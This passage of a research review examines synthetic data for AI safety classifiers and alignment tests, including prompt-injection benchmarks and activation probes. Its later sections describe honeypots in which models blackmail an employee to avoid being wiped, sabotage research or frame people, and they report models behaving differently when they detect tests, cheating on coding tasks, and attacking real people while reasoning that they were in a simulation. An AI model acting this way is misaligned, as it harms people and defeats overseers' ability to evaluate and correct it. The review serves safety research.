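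The edits don't prove that even Haiku relied on an irrelevant cue. The new tag makes it clearer that the text comes from outside, which is relevant to safety. A tool name is also legitimate evidence, so caution may be reasonable when a meaningless code replaces it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have independent reviewers confirm that the edits preserved the correct labels. The sample is also small, and the whole effect of renaming the tag came from six steps.

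### Training on generated records

The audit tested guard models that were already trained, so it can't show whether synthetic training data made any of them sensitive to a cue. Li and colleagues did vary the training data. They reasoned that a model trained on generated records might learn the generator's artifacts, in which case it should not improve on records from other sources. They generated 2,000 new records with the process behind ATBench, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on them, and tested it before and after fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

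| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge: safe or unsafe, accuracy | 81.0 | 87.6 | 6.6 |
| R-Judge: safe or unsafe, F1 | 82.0 | 87.3 | 5.3 |
| ATBench: source of the risk, accuracy | 6.6 | 32.2 | 25.6 |
| ATBench: type of failure, accuracy | 3.0 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| ATBench: resulting harm, accuracy | 8.2 | 31.5 | 23.3 |

The gains look much larger on ATBench than on R-Judge, but the tasks differ, so the gap between the gains does not measure inflation. On R-Judge, the model decides whether a record is safe, while on ATBench it receives an unsafe record and must pick one of 8 sources, one of 14 types of failure and one of 10 harms. Comparing the two would require knowing how well the trained model separates safe from unsafe records on ATBench, which Li and colleagues do not report.

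Before training, the model did worse on all three ATBench tasks than random guessing among the categories, which would average 12.5%, 7.1% and 10%, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the categories. Some may also come from traces of the generator. In two of the shortened example records that Li and colleagues print, the attacker's text sits in a field named "_injected_instruction". The field does not reveal whether a record is safe, since one of the two is safe and the other unsafe, but it would help a model identify the source of the risk.

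### Where R-Judge's records came from

Yuan and colleagues assembled most of R-Judge from earlier research datasets. Li and colleagues describe it as a set of real agent records, a description its documentation does not support, and conclude that their own data teach patterns that carry over to real use.

| Source | Records | How the text arose |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 414 | GPT-4 drafted the requests and attacks, and researchers revised them |
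| ToolEmu | 81 | A language model simulated the tools |
| AgentMonitor | 24 | An agent worked on the open internet, and researchers wrote the unsafe examples |
| Written for R-Judge | 55 | Annotators wrote or altered cases, with help from ChatGPT |

R-Judge's counts add up to 574, five more than its stated total of 569. InjecAgent supplies 414 of the records, about 73% of the benchmark. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built InjecAgent by combining 17 user requests with 62 attacks, so each request appears in an average of about 24 of those 414 records. The tool's reply is a template with a gap for the attack, and in cases of data theft GPT-4 also generated the stolen data. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* introduced ToolEmu, which also uses a language model to simulate the tools.

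Only the 24 R-Judge records taken from AgentMonitor, 4% of the total, could come from an agent that used real tools. For AgentMonitor, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, collected 1,965 outputs from AutoGPT, an early agent, as it worked on 29 tasks. They read 100, found none unsafe, and so wrote 30 unsafe outputs themselves. R-Judge may therefore contain no record of an agent doing real harm.

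Six human annotators, all coauthors of the R-Judge paper, judged whether each record was safe and described the risk in the unsafe ones. *AgentAuditor* (2025) rates the quality of these labels highly but criticizes the benchmark's small size. Like WildGuardTest, R-Judge has human labels and mostly model-written inputs, but its text comes from a different process than the training data.

### From a possible shortcut to an actual one

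The improvement on R-Judge still counts in favor of Li and colleagues' data. It amounts to about 37 more records judged correctly, which would be too many to attribute to chance if the records were independent, though repeated requests make them less independent. Different researchers built R-Judge with older models, and its records are much shorter than ATBench's. The trained model scored 87.6% on R-Judge, slightly higher than the 85.1% scored by the much larger Qwen3 model that generated the training data. A habit peculiar to that generator is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

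Shared features of generated records could account for some of the gain. Both datasets lay out thoughts, actions and results in the same way, and both include planted instructions, the subject of most of R-Judge. As in the inference experiments, a model's success on another generator's data can overstate its success on text that people wrote. Li and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on 2,000 records from another source, so the gain could come from practice at judging agent records of any kind, which would be useful but not specific to this generator.

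Tool names predict AgentDojo's labels very well, yet replacing them hardly affected TS-Guard, so a guard does not necessarily use every cue available to it. But TS-Guard still had the tools' descriptions and may have recognized the tools from those. Nobody has yet run the paired edits on Li and colleagues' small model before and after its training, which would show whether generated records made it rely more on such cues.

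## Model-written training data tested on text written by people

Li and colleagues' agent records raised a small model's score on R-Judge, but most of R-Judge's text is also model-written. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that synthetic data can teach more than its style. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on medical reports, social media posts and other text from outside sources. The probes are trained to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. A developer could then send the flagged conversations to a larger and more expensive monitor.

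### Situations first, prompts second

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, the prompts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers split the task into two steps. First, GPT-4o described a pair of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and source of risk. In one pair, a class finds that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin.

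GPT-4o then wrote one text for each situation. The two texts in a pair had the same assigned tone, language and style, and GPT-4o was instructed to make them as similar as the situations allowed. An angry tone or the use of Hindi should therefore be only weakly correlated with the label.

GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, and removed texts containing the most misleading words it relied on. About 8,000 texts remained.

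The bag-of-words classifier was right on 88.9% of the training data. Some of its most predictive words, such as "crisis" and "emergency", are reasonable evidence of high stakes. Others are accidents of the dataset, such as "whiskers", which predicted low stakes, probably because pets were one of the assigned topics. McKenzie and colleagues did not train a comparison probe on unfiltered text, so the value of the filter is unknown.

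### Six outside test sets

The table describes the test sets. The last column shows how much each set's word frequencies differ from those of the training text (KL divergence, where 0 means identical).

| Test set | Contents | Items | Average length (tokens) | Distance from training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 |
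| ToolACE | Generated conversations with tool calls | 734 | 804 | 2.11 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 1.76 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 1.81 |
| MTS-Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 328 | 2.50 |
| Held-out synthetic text | GPT-4o's texts | – | 99 | 0.02 |

McKenzie and colleagues class every outside set except ToolACE as natural, although a language model wrote the assistant's side of the HH-RLHF conversations.

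The probe, which used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, had an average AUC of about 0.916 on the six outside sets and more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic text, which puts the inflation at 0.07 or more. An untrained probe would score 0.5 on both, so training added about 0.42 on outside text and at least 0.49 on synthetic text. Roughly 85% of the gain on synthetic text carried over to the outside sets.

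The probe's performance on the outside sets is hard to explain by style alone. Those sets differ greatly from the training text in vocabulary and length. Each is also half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so recognizing which dataset a text came from doesn't help a probe, whereas it could in Fomin's pool of prompts. A classifier that McKenzie and colleagues trained on word statistics from the same synthetic data did much worse than the probe on the outside sets, so the probe had learned more than word statistics.

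The probe still relied too heavily on some words. In a set of about 100 handwritten tests, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation.

The probe's good average AUC also doesn't mean it is accurate enough to use alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes texts, it detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe detected far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which a developer might accept if a flag only triggers a second check.

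For the four test sets that had spare examples, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on some of these real examples from the intended setting. As few as 32 improved the average AUC, and with more the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same job. Even with 256 real examples, a probe first trained on synthetic text did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

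### One model labeled both sides

GPT-4o also labeled the outside test sets. A probe could score well by learning to match GPT-4o's "high-stakes" labels, even if people would disagree with them. Using human-written test text doesn't remove this problem, because the match is in judgment rather than style. The researchers also dropped test items that GPT-4o labeled ambiguous, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

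McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked the labels by rating 20 items from each outside set themselves, with two people per item. Their high-or-low judgments matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time and each other's 77.6%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, at 75.0% with GPT-4o and 58.3% between people. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the sample is small and the raters were the paper's main contributors. They don't report the probe's AUC against the human labels, which would have tested the concern directly.

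Another result suggests that the shared labeler explains only a small part of the score. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained on GPT-4o's labels, did slightly better than the probe when the researchers prompted it to classify the texts. (The paper gives Llama's average AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.) GPT-4o's high-stakes labels can't be very unusual if another company's model produces similar ones, though both models' labels could differ from people's in the same way.

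*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) came closer to separating the two roles. It reused four of the six test sets with GPT-4o's labels, but its training text came from four other models (Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra). Each training text was labeled with the class requested in the prompt. With 590 examples and a prompt that contained no information about the tests, probes on Gemma 3 27B reached an average AUC between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the generator. So a probe can do well on these tests without GPT-4o writing or labeling its training text. GPT-4o's labels did have a minor role, because Checkervarty used a separate set of labeled examples from the same sources to decide when to stop training.

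The same study offers some evidence against the idea that a style common to all model-written text raises scores. ToolACE was the hardest of the four test sets, although it is entirely synthetic and such a style should have made it the easiest. With prompts that described the test sets, the average AUC was 0.82 on ToolACE and 0.96 to 0.98 on the others. However, ToolACE is also hard for a separate reason, which is that the stakes of a routine tool call often depend on facts outside the conversation.

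### Cyberbullying messages written by students

A second test on human writing gave weaker results. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained BERT classifiers to detect harmful messages in WhatsApp chats. For the original dataset, groups of about ten students acted out bullying cases in assigned roles, and linguists labeled the messages. The researchers then had three language models write new chats based on the same cases, and had language models label the messages. They tested every classifier on the same 439 messages from the students' chats, 30.3% of which were harmful. The table shows the results for training sets of equal size, averaged over ten runs.

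| Training data | Harmful messages in the dataset (%) | Accuracy on students' messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students' chats | 30 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 | 17 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 69.7 |
| Grok 2 | 65 | 48.2 |

A classifier that called every message harmless would be right 69.7% of the time. Training on GPT-4's chats did no better than this baseline. Training on Llama's chats beat it by 4.0 points, and training on the students' own chats beat it by 11.2. A larger set of Llama chats raised accuracy to 75.5%, which is 5.8 points above the baseline. Kazemi and colleagues describe this best synthetic result as close to the authentic one, but its gain over the baseline is only about half as large.

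Style may have little to do with these failures. GPT-4's chats contained so few harmful messages that a classifier could learn to call nearly everything harmless, and Grok's contained so many that one could learn to call nearly everything harmful. A different classification threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kazemi and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not AUC, so the effect of the wrong proportion of harmful messages can't be separated from the effect of unrealistic text. GPT-4o classified 83.1% of the students' messages correctly when given the annotation guidelines, so a model can evidently recognize bullying well even when a related model's chats are poor data for training a classifier to do so.

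Kazemi and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data. The best mixture combined all the students' training messages with 40% as many from GPT-4, and scored 82.2%. That is 1.3 points higher than the score with the students' messages alone, a difference of about six test messages. On the development set, the difference was only 0.1 points.

Training on half of the authentic data alone scored 80.4%, while a half-and-half mixture of authentic and synthetic data scored 79.8% with each generator. The synthetic half did not improve the score, although the researchers conclude from the mixture's result that it can replace half of the authentic data. Synthetic data helped more when authentic data was scarcer. Training on a fifth of the students' messages gave 75.3% accuracy, and adding generated chats raised it to between 76.2% and 77.6%.

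### Harmless twins in a borrowed style

McKenzie and colleagues' pairs share a tone but describe different events, so their vocabulary still differs. The twins in *HaloGuard 1.0* are more alike. They share a topic, an imitated tone and as much alarming vocabulary as possible, so a word such as "malware" should not reveal the label. The harmless twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or journalistic.

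The developers control other surface features in a similar way. They add role-play frames and unusual encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts. Because the generator is wordy, they ask it for shorter texts than they want, and they rewrite some prompts to sound less like a language model. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins.

The report includes no results for an otherwise identical guard model trained without the twins or without the borrowed styles, so the scores on individual tests are the best available evidence of these methods' effect. The table compares the smaller HaloGuard model with the best other guard model on each test.

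| Test | Supplied styles to imitate? | HaloGuard 0.8B, F1 | Best other guard model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 75.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 95.9 | 88.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Aegis | Yes | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.7 | 100.0 |

HaloGuard's two largest leads are on tests whose training portions supplied styles, as would be expected if matching style raised its scores. But it trailed on Aegis, which also supplied styles, and two of the other three tests leave almost no room for a lead. Borrowed style also can't easily explain the result on WildGuardTest. WildGuard's own training prompts should match that test more closely than HaloGuard's imitations of them do, yet WildGuard scored only 88.9. Something else must account for much of HaloGuard's 7-point lead there,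 perhaps a newer base model or the much larger dataset.

Twins can also introduce new cues. The plan for each harmless twin lists four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or incidents. If these often appear in the finished prompts, a guard model could learn to treat requests that mention an agency as safe. Wu and Wei found leftover cues even in twins written to avoid them.

Balancing one feature across labels doesn't always stop a guard model from reacting to it. Translating both twins reduced HaloGuard's false alarms on non-Latin scripts but didn't eliminate them. In the multilingual evaluation, the smaller model wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages. The developers attribute this to limited coverage, since these two groups had smaller shares of harmful examples than English and lost more of them when translation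 models refused to translate.

### Covering the kinds of conversation

Checkervarty examined coverage more systematically, with probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept has four to six outside test sets, each representing a different kind of conversation. For instruction following, one involves needless refusals and another involves answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

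Probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUC after 80 examples, but instruction probes needed several hundred. This is because training on one kind of high-stakes conversation helps a probe detect the others, while training on needless refusals does little to help it detect contradicted documents. No single kind of instruction failure was much harder to learn. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test, a probe typically made half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 11 examples, whatever the concept. With a mixture of kinds, reaching that point typically took about 8 examples for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction following.

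A developer can estimate this effect from generated data alone. The method is to train a probe on one kind of conversation, test it on the other kinds, and average the AUC. If that average is T and there are K kinds, then

mixed examples needed per own-kind example ≈ 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)

The estimate is 1 when examples transfer perfectly (T = 1) and K when they don't transfer at all (T = 0.5), because then only one example in K is useful. For instruction following, K was 6 and T was 0.80, which gives an estimate of 3.0. For high-stakes situations, K was 4 and T was 0.98, which gives 1.1. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 8 of 13 test sets for generated data and on 12 of 14 for real data.

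The study's appendix also contains a useful check for stylistic matching, although that was not its purpose. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of generated example and tested them on the other kinds in the same generated set and on the outside test sets. Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of real example and tested them on the outside sets. These are the median AUCs.

| Concept | Trained on generated text, tested on the same generator's text | Trained on generated text, tested on outside sets | Trained on real examples, tested on outside sets |
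|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Probes trained on generated examples scored nearly as well on the outside sets as probes trained on real ones for two of the concepts, and 0.07 worse for the third. A developer who tested only on the generator's own text would have overestimated the probes by 0.13 to 0.18. Some of that overestimate may come from clearer cases in the generated text rather than from its style. The outside sets for the last two concepts also contain templates and model-written replies, so the comparison is between one generator's text and text from other sources, not strictly between model-written and human-written text.

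Adding more examples did not close every gap. Probes trained on enough real examples of the same kind as the test set reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every test set, while those trained on generated examples of that kind typically leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Basing the prompts on actual examples from a test set raised this limit by up to 0.23. Filtering the generated sets by wording or shape made no difference, which is a reason to doubt that the bag-of-words filter was essential to McKenzie and colleagues' result, though the two studies used different data.

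### Variety among generated violations

Covering the right kinds of conversation may not be enough if the examples within each kind are nearly identical. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, using a method that adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its answers toward a chosen fault. The faults were toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. The researchers replaced the faulty answers in existing training sets with generated ones, kept the original good answers, trained detectors on the modified sets, and tested them on each dataset's original test split.

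Stronger steering produced the fault more reliably but made the answers more repetitive in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The best steered data produced better detectors than ordinary prompting for three of the four faults. However, only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting, and the best unfaithfulness detector had an AUC of only about 0.70.

How reliably the generator produced the fault did not predict detector quality well, and for sycophancy and unfaithfulness the two were negatively correlated. Deshpande and colleagues then combined this reliability measure with a measure of how coherent the answers were. The combined score's correlation with detector AUC was 0.38 for sycophancy and −0.05 for unfaithfulness. Adding a measure of varied phrasing raised these correlations to 0.43 and 0.27. The improvement is modest, and each correlation is based on 28 detectors.

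The training sets in this study had a flaw that could have caused some of the poor results. One model wrote all the faulty answers, while the good answers came from the original dataset. As in MedHallu and HaluEval QA, a detector could separate the two by recognizing the writer. Here the test answers all came from the original datasets, so that shortcut would lower the detector's score instead of raising it. Repetitive answers would make the writer easier to recognize, which may be one reason variety helped. Deshpande and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by having the same model write the good answers too.

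## Training Claude on scenarios that resemble its alignment test

The systems discussed so far have mostly been classifiers, which judge text written by others. Developers also test how a chat model itself behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, on model-written scenarios that closely resembled one of these tests. The model's score on the test improved greatly, but its results on a broader audit did not improve as much. Training on a much smaller dataset, also written by Claude, produced an equally good test score and better audit results.

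### A goal and a temptation

The test consists of honeypots, fictional dilemmas in which the model has a goal and comes across an unethical way to reach it. In one, Claude works as an agent that reads and answers a company's email, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that the company is about to wipe Claude and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Claude can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Models that choose blackmail often write that their goal is important and that being wiped would end their work on it.

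The main score is the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, which involve blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time before any extra training. Anthropic pretrained it before publishing the blackmail scenario, so it could not have learned about the test from its pretraining data.

Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehavior came from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety data at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In their view, when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes many science fiction stories about AIs that turn on people. To test this, they replaced the name Claude in a sabotage scenario with randomly chosen names, and misbehavior rose significantly. The change works as a paired edit because sabotage is wrong whatever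 the AI is called. A superficial feature of the prompt was therefore affecting Sonnet 4's behavior before any honeypot training.

### Training on ten thousand good examples

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in a region, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers collected responses and used a judge model to discard any in which the assistant gave in to the temptation. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words).

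Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Filtering the responses with the model Anthropic used to score answers during training worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

Next, the researchers improved the responses by generating them with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training on the responses. In the boat scenario, an ordinary response mostly discussed the safety of the vessels and rejected sabotage only briefly. With the added instruction, the model also refused,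 but spent more time on the ethical reasons for refusing.

This cut misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind cut it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so dataset size alone does not explain the improvement from better responses.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
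|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### The same test score with a better audit

Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment, which uses models to check for many kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version to test whether the improvement extended beyond the honeypots. They report that training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this assessment.

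Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on this kind of data. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it supports the same conclusion.

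If the audit represents Claude's general conduct, most of the 21-point improvement on the honeypots is inflation. An exact figure would be meaningless because the two measures use different scales. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training against the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, a harm that an inflation figure would not capture.

For the advice dataset, Claude wrote conversations in which the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay this approval causes. The assistant declines to choose a threshold and instead suggests faster approval procedures and automatic responses limited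 to steps that are easy to reverse.

This dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest honeypot-like one and produced the same improvement on the test. The model trained on it also had the best result of the models compared on the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior. The conversations didn't include an AI working as an agent or facing a threat, yet training on them changed how the model behaved when it had to act. When given Kyle's emails, the model listed five options, including blackmail, and chose to accept the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it.

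### What the training data had in common with the test

Claude wrote the advice dataset too, so the use of model-written training data cannot explain the poor audit result. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts in the advice dataset to remove recurring patterns, such as users who introduced themselves by name or supplied far more background than a real person would. Another set of guidelines listed "You are" as an overused opening for system prompts. Without the prompt rewriting, misbehavior on the honeypots was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. More natural prompts therefore made little or no difference to the test score, though they might still matter for behavior elsewhere.

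Rewriting the responses mattered far more. In the last step of the pipeline, Claude received each conversation along with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and revised the response to fit it better. Without this step, training reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 19%, so nearly all of the improvement evidently came from the quality of the advice rather than from its being about dilemmas.

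Before any rewriting, both datasets contained responses that Claude had generated with an extra instruction to behave well. Training on these responses gave 3% misbehavior with the honeypot-like scenarios and 19% with the advice. This comparison is rough because the honeypot-like dataset was about ten times as large and the instructions differed. Still, it fits the idea that training on scenarios built like the test raises the test score more easily, while less similar data needs better responses to reach the same score.

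Scenario structure is the most plausible source of that advantage. The honeypot-like scenarios repeatedly combined a strong goal, an obstacle and an unethical way around it. A model could learn to reason about ethics only when those elements appear together. Surface style could also contribute, because Claude's habits of phrasing would recur across the scenarios. The experiments don't separate the two effects. Doing so would require honeypots that people wrote in a different style, or Claude-written scenarios with a different structure.

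Another explanation is that the honeypot-like data had worse responses. They showed the right behavior and, in the better versions, gave ethical reasons for it, but Claude revised only the advice responses against the constitution. That revision could account for part of the advice dataset's advantage on the audit. Testing this would require revising the honeypot responses in the same way, retraining the model and repeating the audit.

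### Documents, stories and unused tools

Two other experiments in the same paper help distinguish the effect of resemblance from more general learning. In one, Claude wrote documents that looked like ordinary web text, including blog posts and podcast transcripts about its constitution. The researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a base model (one not yet trained to act as a chat assistant) on this text, followed by ordinary conversations. A large, well-constructed dataset of this kind reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than in the earlier experiments because both the model and the measure were different.

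The documents and stories differed from the honeypots in form, and the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations, so a match in style or plot probably doesn't explain the drop. The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses. Training on the documents and then on high-quality example conversations improved every metric on a lightweight version of the audit.

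The second experiment made the training prompts look more like the test. The researchers took existing chats in which users make harmful requests and added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts, leaving the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model's honeypot scores still improved somewhat faster when the training mixture included these chats.

Format alone can affect how well good behavior carries over to a test. But the gain is not necessarily inflation, because agents in real use also have tools and long system prompts, so the same change brings the training data closer to real use as well as to the test.

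### A second test that models also run

The audit also has weaknesses. In Petri, an automated auditing system of this type that Anthropic researchers use, an auditor model receives a short description of a situation to explore. It invents a system prompt, tools and any files the situation needs, then talks with the model under test. Another model can then judge the transcript. Such an audit covers more situations than three honeypots, but models still write most of the text and make most of the judgments.

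A Claude judge could favor responses that sound like Claude's constitution, and the rewriting step makes the advice dataset a good source of them. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a similar problem, because GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test text. Both of the datasets compared here contained Claude's prose, so a general preference for it can't explain why the advice data did better. The judge's preference for a particular way of discussing ethics might explain some of the difference, and human ratings of a sample of audit transcripts would show how much.

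Kutasov and colleagues also caution that the audit covers a finite set of failures and that Opus 4.5's 0% score on the honeypots does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

### Measuring whether an audit looks real

A classifier that learns a shortcut gets some items wrong, but a chat model can also learn that a certain kind of scene is a test and behave well mainly in such scenes. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas with exemplary responses might teach it this habit. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure whether this happened to Sonnet 4. If it did, even a varied audit whose scenes also looked artificial could give too favorable a result.

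Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed a measure of how artificial an audit looks. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. The realism win rate of an audit is

realism win rate = comparisons in which the judge picks the audit as real / all comparisons

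A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Kissane and colleagues prefer this to asking a model whether a single transcript looks like a test, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real use as a test.

The researchers applied the measure to five coding scenarios, with ten audits of each. In every scenario, the user asks the model to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one of the tests is impossible to pass. The audit checks whether the model cheats, for example by altering the test. The researchers compared the transcripts with Kissane's real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

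The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything itself and 32.8% when it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In a related analysis, the judge's written reasons also changed. The judge called the audit "too clean" much less often, and cited unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to simulate.

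Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge still identified the audit about two thirds of the time. A model that changes its behavior only when it is nearly certain it isn't being tested could have behaved the same way in both versions of the audits.

Real resources helped much less in a scenario closer to the honeypots, where the model learns that a newer version will replace it and has a chance to block the shutdown. The situation itself made the scenario recognizable as a test, and the win rate stayed near zero even with the real resources. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

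Real situations can look like tests for the same reason. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to judge conversations with harmful requests less realistic. A developer cannot fix this by making the generator's text more natural, since people wrote those requests. But the comparison used only 30 transcripts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

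### Test recognition in newer models

Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

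Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator reviewed each audit transcript using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 did both in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

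*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. peralice added one line to the start of a task that tempts the model to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. But adding a line to the same task isolates the effect of announcing a test much better than comparing two different tests would.

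Recognizing a test does not always improve behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. All six models studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

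Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect. This may help to reconcile their result with peralice's, because the line about a benchmark of agent behavior contains a hint about the objective as well as the fact that there is a test. The models and tasks also differed.

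These findings suggest a more specific danger in training on scenarios that resemble a test. A model could learn what honeypots measure and then produce the expected behavior whenever it recognizes one. Sonnet 4's training examples all taught the same lesson about the same type of scenario, which would make the objective easy to infer. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trained on honeypots is more sensitive to signs of a test than one trained on advice.

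Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to its cybersecurity exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

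## Benchmarks that favor the model that wrote them

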